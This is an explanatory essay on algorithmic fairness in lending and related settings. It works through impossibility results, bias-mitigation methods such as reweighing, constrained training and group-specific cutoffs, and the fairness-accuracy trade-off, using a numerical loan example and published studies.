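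This lender treats the same score differently depending on the applicant's group, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a rational decision-maker who ignores group membership can sometimes use a calibrated score and still make decisions with equal error rates. In the loan example, whoever produces the scores could report 0.8 for the same 400 people in A and 0.467 for the other 600. In B, they could report 0.64 for the roughly 333 approved people and 0.28 for the rest. Each score equals the share of people with that score who repay, and a lender with a cutoff of 0.5 would make the same decisions as before without asking about anyone's group. This works only because the scores leave out information. Of the 600 people with a score of 0.467, 300 have a 60% chance of repaying, and a lender who knew who they were would approve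 them.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, require only half of the balance condition on the scores. They plot x on the horizontal axis and 1 − y on the vertical axis. For a given base rate p, every calibrated set of scores falls on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, and more accurate scores lie closer to the origin. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. This is a geometric version of the proof above. But if only x or only y has to match, the two groups can sit at different points, each on its own line.

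To do this, their algorithm picks a random share of one group and replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate. As more scores are replaced, x and 1 − y both rise, until the chosen one matches the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors, assuming the other group's scores cannot be improved. They are unhappy with this solution because it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and it discards information about people chosen at random.

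The method had different results on three datasets. For income predictions, it could equalize the false negative measure (1 − y) between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. For heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, the only requirement was that a weighted sum of both errors match, which changed the predictions very little because the sums were already close. On COMPAS, it was impossible to equalize the false positive measure. Even if every white defendant's score were replaced with the white base rate, the average score for white defendants who didn't reoffend would still be too low to match that of Black defendants who didn't reoffend.

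The loan example fails in the same way. Even if the lender discards everything it knows about A and gives all 1,000 people a score of 0.6, repayers in A still average 0.6, compared with 0.5 in B. Pleiss and colleagues also show that imposing two different balance requirements makes the full impossibility result apply again. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

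### How large is the conflict in practice?

Few regulators would insist on exact equality, so a lot depends on how quickly the conflict fades when the definitions only have to hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three of their conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or the average repayer's score is at least 1 − f(ε), where

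f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. For 5%, it is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 difference between A and B, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything in the loan example.

Smola and Smola give a sharper result. For calibrated scores,

(p_A − p_B) × (x_A + 1 − y_A) = p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B)

The right side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps, and it must equal the difference in base rates multiplied by the sum of the two average errors in A. In the loan example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.167, and both gaps are 0.167. To bring both gaps within 0.05, the lender would need average errors in A that add up to at most 0.25. Repayers in A would then have to score at least 0.75 higher on average than defaulters in A, compared with 0.167 higher now. Models that predict life outcomes rarely come close to a difference of 0.75, so this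 version of the conflict is large when base rates differ by 20 percentage points.

Weak predictions instead reduce the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity. Under equalized odds, the approval rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR). With the decisions described above, the difference is 0.2 × 0.333, or less than 7 percentage points, because the lender approves 40% of A and 33.3% of B. Someone who cares about these two definitions but not predictive parity could reasonably consider that close enough.

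Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They searched in steps of one percentage point for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the measures had to match exactly between groups and 199,314 when each could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. These combinations are arithmetically possible, but whether any model can achieve a particular one depends on how well the features predict the outcome.

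Their experiments on real data have a similar limitation, because the program that chose which people to flag used the true outcomes. For 16 prediction tasks from five datasets, it had to flag people so that all three measures nearly matched and 30% of the flags were wrong. For defaults among Taiwanese borrowers, where the rates for men and women differed by 3.3 points, it found a solution however many people it had to flag. It found none for a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points. It also found none for the examination in Ukrainian, where the rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, a gap that is small in points but large in proportion. Its solutions prove that a suitable list of people exists, but a lender who has only the applicants' features might never find it.

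Bell and colleagues also found that approximate fairness is easier to achieve when there are fewer positive decisions, but the loan example suggests some caution. Suppose the lender approves all 100 people in B with a score of 0.8, and 150 of the 400 in A, chosen at random. PPV is 80% and TPR is 20% in both groups, and the false positive rates are 7.5% in A and 3.3% in B, so the groups are within 5 points of each other on all three measures. But the lender now makes 250 loans instead of 1,000, and defaulters in A are still 2.25 times as likely to be approved as those in B. The gap shrank because all the rates fell, so a tolerance in percentage points can allow large relative differences when rates are low.

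A single fairness metric is poor evidence that a model is fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that studies reporting only one metric can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. It reports gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds for every domain it covers.

A longer checklist helps, but it can't certify that a model is fair in every respect. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ at all in the distribution of their features, then for any finite list of comparisons that come out equal, there is another that doesn't. They conclude that no such checklist can establish fairness. That seems too strong morally, because the remaining difference might be in something nobody cares about, such as how many people in each group own a red car.

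Training without a fairness constraint tends to favour calibration, one side of the COMPAS dispute. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) finds that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error is often calibrated for each group without extra computation. Where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated model's scores will be unbalanced between the groups, and changing that takes a deliberate intervention.

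## How do algorithms impose a fairness constraint, and what does each method change?

Developers can impose a fairness constraint by changing the data, the training or the decisions. The choice matters to loan applicants because two methods designed to meet the same definition of fairness can give loans to different people.

### Changing the data

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gives each past case a weight so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. For a person in group g with outcome y,

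weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The numerator is how common such people would be if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common they actually are. In the loan example, half of the 2,000 applicants are in A and half of all applicants repay, so under independence 25% of applicants would be repayers in A. The actual share is 30%, so each repayer in A gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. Defaulters in A make up 20% of applicants and get a weight of 1.25. In B, repayers get 1.25 and defaulters get 0.83. After weighting, the 600 repayers in A count as 500, and so do the 400 defaulters. The same happens in B, so both groups have a base rate of 50% in the weighted training data.

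For learning procedures that can't handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others in the proportions the weights would have given. They also describe "massaging", a more intrusive method that changes the recorded outcomes. With the loan records, it would relabel 100 repayers in A as defaulters, starting with the lowest-scoring, and 100 defaulters in B as repayers, starting with the highest-scoring.

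If the model can see group membership, it is easy to work out what reweighing does to the scores. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the formula for a correctly specified logistic regression. The logarithm of the odds of a positive outcome moves by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g)

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the loan example, this divides everyone's odds of repaying by 1.5 in A and multiplies them by 1.5 in B.

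| Original score | After reweighing, in A | After reweighing, in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The 300 people in A who had 0.6 and the 300 people in B who had 0.4 now score exactly at the cutoff. Suppose the lender still wants to make 1,000 loans. It approves the 700 people above the cutoff and draws lots among those at the cutoff for the other 300 loans, which gives 550 approvals in A and 450 in B. The gap in approval rates falls from 40 points to 10. Some gap remains because reweighing equalizes the base rates in the training data, not the approval rates. The scores also lose their calibration. Among people with a new score of 0.5, 60% of those in A repay, compared with 40% of those in B.

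If the model instead can't see the group and its only input is the original score, reweighing turns 0.6 into 0.58 and 0.4 into 0.42 for everybody. A developer could then apply the method correctly and report having done so without changing any of the lender's decisions.

Who is harmed by narrowing the gap between groups depends on the groups' sizes. Ionescu and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 people, 3,000 times for each scenario, in which a model predicts something like an illness, so that a false negative is a missed case. When a minority of 20% had the higher rate of illness (13.5% against 10%), reweighing cut the gap in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. It also raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. About three quarters of the apparent progress towards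 equal miss rates came from missing more of the minority's cases. When the majority had the higher rate of illness, only 15% of the progress came from missing more cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed these effects.

The pattern follows from the formula, because reweighing pulls each group towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's. Suppose only 250 people in A had applied, with the same mix of scores, alongside the usual 1,000 in B. The overall repayment rate would be 44%. After reweighing, people in A who had scored 0.6 and people in B who had scored 0.4 would all score 0.44, below the cutoff. The approval rate in A would fall from 70% to 40%, while the rate in B would stay at 30%. The gap would shrink by 30 points only because fewer people in A would get loans.

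These simulations assume accurate records. As Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge, if doctors had failed to diagnose many people in one group, raising that group's predicted risk might correct an error rather than create one. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) replaces the formula with an evolutionary search for the weights, and reports that the search's effectiveness depends on the fairness objective.

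### Changing the training

The reductions method, from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. It treats training as a game over the quantity

error(Q) + λ₁ × (violation₁ − c₁) + … + λ_K × (violation_K − c_K)

where Q is a classifier (a rule that approves or refuses) or a mixture of them. Each violation measures how far a group's rate is above or below the overall rate, c is the amount allowed, and λ is a price. One player chooses Q to make the total small. The other chooses the prices, up to a fixed limit, to make it large.

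At the start the constraint weights cancel out, so the first classifier is the one the lender would have trained without the fairness constraint. One player then raises the weights on violated constraints. This changes the penalty for each decision in the training data, and the other player retrains the classifier with the new penalties. The rounds continue until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The final product is the average of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, the lender picks one of them at random and follows its decision.

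The method finishes with a lottery rather than the last classifier because every classifier it trains may miss the constraint, as happens in the loan example. To enforce demographic parity between two groups of equal size, the method adds a penalty δ to every approval in A and subtracts δ from the penalty for every approval in B. Approving someone in A with score s now has an expected penalty of 1 − s + δ, while refusing them has an expected penalty of s. The best cutoff is therefore 0.5 + δ/2 in A and 0.5 − δ/2 in B. As long as δ is below 0.2, the cutoffs don't pass anybody's score, and the lender still approves 700 people in A and 300 in B. Just above 0.2, everybody in A with a score of 0.6 is refused and everybody in B with a score of 0.4 is approved, which changes the totals to 400 and 600. The gap in approval rates jumps from 40 percentage points in favour of A to 20 in favour of B,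 and no value of δ makes the rates equal.

Randomly choosing between the two rules for each applicant can equalize approvals across the groups, which neither rule does alone. If the lender uses the original rule with probability one third and the other rule otherwise, it approves 500 people in each group on average. Someone in A with a score of 0.6 then has a one in three chance of a loan, and someone in B with a score of 0.4 has a two in three chance. In general, mixing classifiers can produce average outcomes between those of the individual classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues need this for their proof that the game converges, and it also allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness.

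The method's result is provably close to the most accurate mixture of classifiers that satisfies the constraint, on new applicants as well as on the training data. The guaranteed margin depends on the number of records from each group. It typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so it is about twice as wide for a group with a quarter as many records. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It can't handle calibration or predictive parity, because those definitions compare people who received the same output, and that set of people changes whenever the classifier changes.

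According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance that the user enters in the software, so a user who enters 5 points may get a gap of 10 points. This makes sense if the software compares each group with the overall rate, as in the formula above, since one group may be above that rate and the other below it.

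Mixtures are also hard to use with large models because, as *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, notes, the developer has to store every intermediate model. The usual alternative is a grid search, which trains one classifier at each of many fixed penalties for unfairness and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Agarwal and colleagues found that this did almost as well on new data. In the loan example, though, a grid search would have to choose between a gap of 40 points in one direction and 20 in the other.

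Neural networks need another approach because their training depends on smooth changes, and an approval jumps from 0 to 1. Developers often replace the approval with a smoother quantity, such as the score minus the cutoff, and require its average to be equal in both groups. Approval rates can still differ widely. Suppose nine people in one group score 0.55 and the tenth scores 0.05, while nine people in another group score 0.45 and the tenth scores 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.5, the average difference is zero in both groups, but the lender approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

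In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) use a smooth curve that stays close to the jump, and impose a strict limit instead of a penalty. They show that if every value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap measured with the curve is at most ε, then the real gap in the training data is at most ε + γ. This guarantee is stronger when the network's scores are further from the cutoff. In the example of the ten people, most scores are so close to the cutoff that γ would be large unless the curve was very steep, so the guarantee would be weak.

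### Changing the decisions

Hardt and colleagues keep the scores unchanged and give each group its own cutoff. For each group, they plot every possible cutoff as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In group A, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 83.3%, while a cutoff of 0.7 gives 20% and 53.3%. If a lender flips a fair coin for each applicant to choose between these cutoffs, the resulting rates are at the midpoint of the line joining the two points. Weighting the coin gives the other points on that line. Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, so their points must be at the same height. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so their points must coincide.

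If the lender keeps the total at 1,000 loans, demographic parity requires it to approve 500 people in each group. To do this with as few wrong decisions as possible, it rejects 200 of the 300 people in A with a score of 0.6 and instead approves 200 of the 300 people in B with a score of 0.4. The approval rates and each applicant's chance of approval are the same as under the reductions method.

For equal opportunity, it approves about 44% of A's applicants at 0.6 and 56% of B's at 0.4, chosen by lot. That makes about 533 approvals in A and 467 in B. Of A's 600 repayers, 320 with a score of 0.8 and 80 with a score of 0.6 get a loan. Of B's 400 repayers, 200 with scores of 0.6 or 0.8 and about 67 with a score of 0.4 get one. The share of repayers approved is therefore 66.7% in both groups. Because the example is symmetrical, the false positive rates also match, at 33.3%, so these decisions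 satisfy equalized odds too, which would rarely happen with real data.

| Rule, with 1,000 loans in total | Approved in A | Approved in B | Who loses a loan | Who gains a loan | True positive rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 0.5 | 700 | 300 | nobody | nobody | 83.3% and 50% |
| Reweighing, with ties drawn by lot | 550 | 450 | 150 in A at 0.6 | 150 in B at 0.4 | 68.3% and 65% |
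| Demographic parity | 500 | 500 | 200 in A at 0.6 | 200 in B at 0.4 | 63.3% and 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 533 | 467 | 167 in A at 0.6 | 167 in B at 0.4 | 66.7% and 66.7% |
| Predictive parity | 768 | 232 | 68 in B at 0.6 | 68 in A at 0.4 | 87.9% and 39.8% |

Predictive parity moves loans in the opposite direction. Approved applicants in B repay slightly less often than those in A, so the lender has to be stricter with B and more lenient with A until both groups repay at the same rate, about 68.6%. B, which already had fewer loans, loses 68 of them. Someone who asks for "a fairness constraint" without specifying which one could get this result.

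Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing to reduce gaps in approval rates, but it ends up closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues remark that their grid search can reproduce reweighing's weights, but only when the search targets equalized odds. The simulations of Ionescu and colleagues also fit this pattern. In one case, reweighing cut the difference in miss rates from 10.3 points to 2.1 but only halved the difference in positive predictions.

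All the constrained rules in the table give different answers to people with identical scores in the same group. Under equal opportunity, 133 people in A with a score of 0.6 get a loan and 167 don't, and a lottery decides which. The lottery also favours applicants in B with a score of 0.4 over applicants in A with a score of 0.6, who are more likely to repay. Some of this happens because the example has only four scores. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs no lottery when scores are continuous, because the lender can adjust each group's cutoff until the rates match. Equalized odds often still needs one, because it has to match two rates and moving a single cutoff changes both. If the model predicts better for one group, the lender may have to add randomness to that group's decisions until they are no better than the other group's.

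### Which method works best?

Researchers widely assumed that group cutoffs were crude and that changing the data or the training would work better. Agarwal and colleagues seemed to support this when they compared methods on four datasets, about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Group cutoffs closed the gap, but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method at a similar level of fairness.

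Hardt and colleagues had proved, however, that no method can do better than adjusting the scores after training if each score equals the true share of people with the same features and group who have the outcome being predicted. This holds for any definition of fairness that depends only on the decision, the group and the outcome. If the scores are slightly off, the result is only slightly worse than the best possible.

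Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained more than 11,000 models to find out which was right in practice. They used 11 evaluation tasks and six datasets, five from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and one on medical spending. On each census dataset, they trained 1,000 models with 20 combinations of methods. Some were ordinary models, and others used one of two methods that change the data or one of three that change the training, including both versions of the reductions method.

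Cruz and Hardt thought that earlier comparisons had been unfair to group cutoffs in two ways. First, researchers usually made the cutoffs achieve exact equality, while other methods could leave a small gap between groups and keep some accuracy in return. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the best group cutoffs for any permitted gap. Second, the methods started from different models, so a fairness method could look better only because its underlying model was better. To address this, they used "unprocessing", which resets a constrained model's group cutoffs to whatever gives the highest accuracy. This undoes the constraint as far as possible and shows how good the underlying scores are.

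They then took the single model that was most accurate after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness, and adjusted its cutoffs to meet each permitted gap in error rates. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. This approach was also much quicker, since the main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

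This is strong evidence for a simple recipe, but its scope is limited. Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds on tables of survey data, where good models probably come close to the true shares. They didn't test images, text or reweighing. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can still help to find good scores. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) argues that methods that change the data have received less attention than the others and lack standard evaluation tools, and offers a framework for evaluating them.

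Panero and colleagues prefer to put the constraint into training, for a different reason. A lender may want to know how likely its model is to break the fairness limit on next year's applicants. They argue that someone who only adjusts outputs treats the model as a black box, and so can't measure the uncertainty that comes from how the developer chose and fitted it. Changing the data has a related drawback, because the developer has to choose the adjustment's settings separately from the model. The objection to adjusting outputs is convincing when a lender buys its scores from another company. But a lender that trains its own model could retrain it on many resampled versions of the data, adjusting the cutoffs each time, to see how much the gap varies.

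To use group cutoffs, the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision and treat applicants differently because of it, which may be illegal. Methods that use the group only during training are appealing largely for this reason.

### Why a blinded model can still use group membership

Deleting a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the data often does little to narrow the gap in predictions between groups. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute. On American census data, the gap between men and women in predictions of high income was 16.5 points with sex in the data and 16.7 without it. Removing sex had more effect on Dutch census data, where the gap in predictions of who had a prestigious job fell from 34.9 points to a still wide 17.9.

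Many developers therefore combine blinding with a constraint. They use everyone's group membership during training to check the approval rates, but the finished model receives only the other features. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this still treats groups differently. A model without access to group membership can raise B's approval rate only by favouring features that are more common in B. If the features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce any rule that uses group membership openly. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people whose features are typical of B, whether or not they belong to B.

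Lipton and colleagues' first demonstration uses 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers hired on work experience alone, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also include hair length, which had no effect on hiring but is greater among women. When the researchers trained a model that did not take gender as an input to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, it favored candidates with long hair. The constraint made the model reject several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom it would otherwise have hired, and hire some long-haired men with less experience.

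They found the same thing in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections to imitate past bias. The other features revealed very little about gender. Even so, the constrained model newly rejected 43 test applicants, including five women whose other features looked more typical of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields like machine learning. A constraint meant to help women therefore leaves women in male-dominated fields worse off and gives others less incentive to follow them.

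To see how many people this affects in the loan example, suppose 80% of the applicants in B live in the north of a city and 80% of those in A live in the south, whatever their score. Suppose also that where people live does not help predict repayment once their score is known. A blinded lender can then reach demographic parity with the fewest errors by approving everyone in the north with a score of at least 0.4 and everyone in the south with a score of 0.8. It approves 500 people in each group, as the group cutoffs did, without asking about anyone's group or drawing lots.

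But the blinded rule gives the loans to different people. In the south, 240 people in A and 40 people in B with a score of 0.6 lose their loans. In the north, 240 people in B and 40 people in A with a score of 0.4 gain loans. This changes the outcome for 560 people, compared with 400 under group cutoffs. It also takes loans from 40 creditworthy applicants in B, the group the constraint was supposed to help, while group cutoffs took none from B.

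Lipton and colleagues prove that a blinded rule can never be more accurate than group cutoffs that approve the same share of each group. They also point out that the better the other features reveal the group, the closer a blinded rule can come to that accuracy. This gives developers a perverse incentive to collect information like home addresses, even when it doesn't help predict who will repay.

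## How much accuracy does a fairness constraint cost?

In the loan example, demographic parity lowers the lender's accuracy by 4 percentage points, from 70% to 66%. With one cutoff of 0.5, the lender makes 600 wrong decisions out of 2,000. To approve 500 people in each group with the fewest extra errors, it refuses 200 people in A with a score of 0.6 and approves 200 people in B with a score of 0.4. Of the 200 in A, 120 would have repaid and 80 would have defaulted, so refusing them raises the errors from 80 to 120. Of the 200 in B, 120 default and 80 repay, so approving them also raises the errors from 80 to 120. The total rises to 680 wrong decisions.

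Equal opportunity reduces accuracy slightly less, because the lender changes its decision about 167 people in each group instead of 200. This adds about 67 errors and leaves accuracy at 66.7%. Predictive parity, which moves 68 loans from B to A, reduces accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

### The frontier

A graph can show every rule the lender could adopt, with the gap in approval rates on one axis and accuracy on the other. The points for the most accurate rule at each gap form the frontier. In the loan example, the frontier is a straight line from 70% accuracy at a gap of 40 points to 66% at a gap of zero, so each 10-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by 1 point. Reweighing, which left a gap of 10 points, is on this line at 67%.

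The line is straight only because the example has so few scores. Changing the best decision about someone with score s adds |2s − 1| expected errors, which is 0.2 at a score of 0.6 but only 0.02 at 0.51. If scores are continuous, the lender can start with the people closest to the cutoff, for whom its predictions were little better than guesses. The first reductions in the gap therefore lower accuracy very little, and later ones lower it more. If people are spread fairly evenly around the cutoff, closing twice as much of the gap lowers accuracy by roughly four times as much. This may be why reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions in the 2026 simulations of Ionescu and colleagues while changing overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

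A binding fairness constraint can't raise accuracy above the unconstrained end of the frontier, because the unconstrained lender could have chosen any of the fair rules too. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes this as the essential argument for a trade-off.

But the argument assumes that the lender has found the most accurate rule, and real developers often haven't. A model trained on limited data picks up accidental patterns, and *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) mentions that a constraint might suppress some of them. A developer whose model is below the frontier may also find another that is fairer and just as accurate. The argument also assumes that the lender measures accuracy on the same population and outcome for which it chose the rule. Much of the dispute about how much fairness reduces accuracy is about this assumption.

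### How large is the cost in practice?

The best-known estimate of a substantial loss from fairness constraints is about bail. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) considered a court that decides which defendants to detain before trial. As with loans, the best rule without a fairness constraint is a single cutoff. The court detains defendants whose chance of committing a violent crime if released is above that cutoff. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates generally require different cutoffs for different races.

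They estimated the loss using ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model without race as an input. For each constraint, they then looked for the cutoffs that would satisfy it and prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. The figures below are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. "Low risk" means the court would have released the person under a single cutoff.

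| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single cutoff detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

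In contrast, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people. Three came from the researchers' work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for teachers.

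| Setting | Places | What the model predicts | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | A jail booking within a year | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 properties | A violation within a year | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils, San Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Not returning to school next year | 25% | Pupils who are old for their grade, and others |
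| Help for classroom appeals, United States | 1,000 appeals | Not reaching the funding goal | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of chosen cases that turned out to have the predicted problem. For fairness, they compared true positive rates between groups, so their constraint was equal opportunity. They set group cutoffs using one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

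Without the adjustment, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people, and in San Salvador the disparity between the groups reached 250%. The group cutoffs substantially reduced these gaps, and precision never changed by more than 1 percentage point. In an early test on one period of the Kansas data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points across all the models tried.

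*Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021), a university news article, quotes Ghani as saying, "You actually can get both." The results mostly support this for programmes like these four. However, each setting had only 5 to 10 test periods, so the statistical tests, which found no significant difference, could easily have missed a small loss of precision. A one-point loss would correspond to 5 people in Kansas and 100 pupils in San Salvador.

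### Why the estimates differ

The 9% from Broward County and the 1 point from Kansas are in different units. In the loan example, demographic parity lowers accuracy by 4 points and raises the number of bad loans from 300 to 340, an increase of 13%. Both figures describe the same 400 changed decisions, but quoting the relative increase in harm makes the effect sound larger than quoting the points does.

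The studies also used different constraints. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that studies finding little or no trade-off often use equalized odds, which a perfect model satisfies, so enforcing it may reduce accuracy very little when predictions are good. They find that constraints that remove causal effects of group membership on the prediction almost always make predictions worse. But good predictions can't fully explain what Rodolfa and colleagues found, because in three of the four settings their models were only about twice as precise as choosing at random.

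Scarcity probably matters more. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when places are few, the cutoff is high and many people in need are just below it, so an agency can equalize the groups with small changes. Suppose the lender can make only 250 loans. It can make them all to people with a score of 0.8, and choosing at random among those 500 people would give about 200 loans to A and 50 to B. The true positive rate would then be 26.7% in A and 10% in B. The lender can achieve equal opportunity by making 150 loans in A and 100 in B, which raises B's rate and lowers A's so that both are 20%, and 80% of borrowers still repay. Demographic parity would require 125 loans in B, where only 100 people have a score of 0.8. The lender would have to make the other 25 loans to people with a score of 0.6, and the share of borrowers who repay would fall to 78%.

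The programme in San Salvador had places for about 3% of pupils, while the simulated court in Florida detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues expect models under a fairness constraint to lose more accuracy where places are less scarce, or where the features predict much less well for one group. They didn't confirm the role of scarcity, because in Kansas the constraint had essentially no effect on precision at any number of places they tried.

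### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these estimates compare decisions with a recorded outcome. Label bias is a systematic gap between that outcome and the one that matters, and it can make a constraint appear to reduce accuracy when it is correcting errors.

The best-known example comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients the software rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health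 Care Risk Algorithm*.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction. According to NIHCM, an American health care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The replacements were an improvement when measured against illness, but a developer who measured accuracy against cost would probably have recorded them as a loss, because the new patients had lower predicted costs.

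Ordinary checks can miss this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later analysis, notes that the models predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity. If a better outcome is available, as it was here, the obvious remedy is to predict that outcome instead of adding a fairness constraint to a model that predicts a bad one.

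Label bias could also reverse the result in the loan example, which so far has assumed correct records. Suppose the records show that 120 of the 300 people in B with a score of 0.4 would repay, but the true number is 180, because the lender lost track of some payments. The single cutoff refuses all 300, so its true accuracy is 67%, not 70%. If the lender adopts demographic parity by approving all of them and refusing 100 people in A with a score of 0.6, each group gets 600 approvals. Accuracy measured against the records falls from 70% to 66%, but true accuracy rises from 67% to 69%. The frontier argument still holds, because a lender with correct records could have reached 70% by approving the 300 people in B without refusing the 100 people in A.

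### Can a constraint recover the best model?

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can sometimes undo the damage completely. They assume that the most accurate rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η, which implies equal base rates. The records for A are accurate. In B, a share β₊ of the repayers and a share β₋ of the defaulters make it into the records, and the records then list a share ν of those repayers as defaulters. If b is B's share of the population, the conditions are

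(1 − b)(1 − 2η) + b[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − b)(1 − 2η) + b[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

When both conditions hold and there is unlimited data, the truly most accurate rule is the one that makes the fewest errors on the biased records among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on those records. The first condition prevents a rule that approves nobody from looking better, and the second does the same for a rule that approves everybody. Both conditions hold for any amount of this bias if B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter.

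For example, suppose B is a third of the population, the best rule approves half of each group, and it is wrong 20% of the time. The records list half of B's repayers as defaulters. Of the people in B whom the best rule would approve, 80% repay, but only 40% are recorded as repaying. An unconstrained model therefore refuses everyone in B, and is right about only half of them. Under equal opportunity, a model that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, where the records clearly show that this is a mistake. The best rule still satisfies the constraint because the recording errors are random among B's repayers, so they don't change the share of recorded repayers it approves. The constraint raises true accuracy in B from 50% to 80%.

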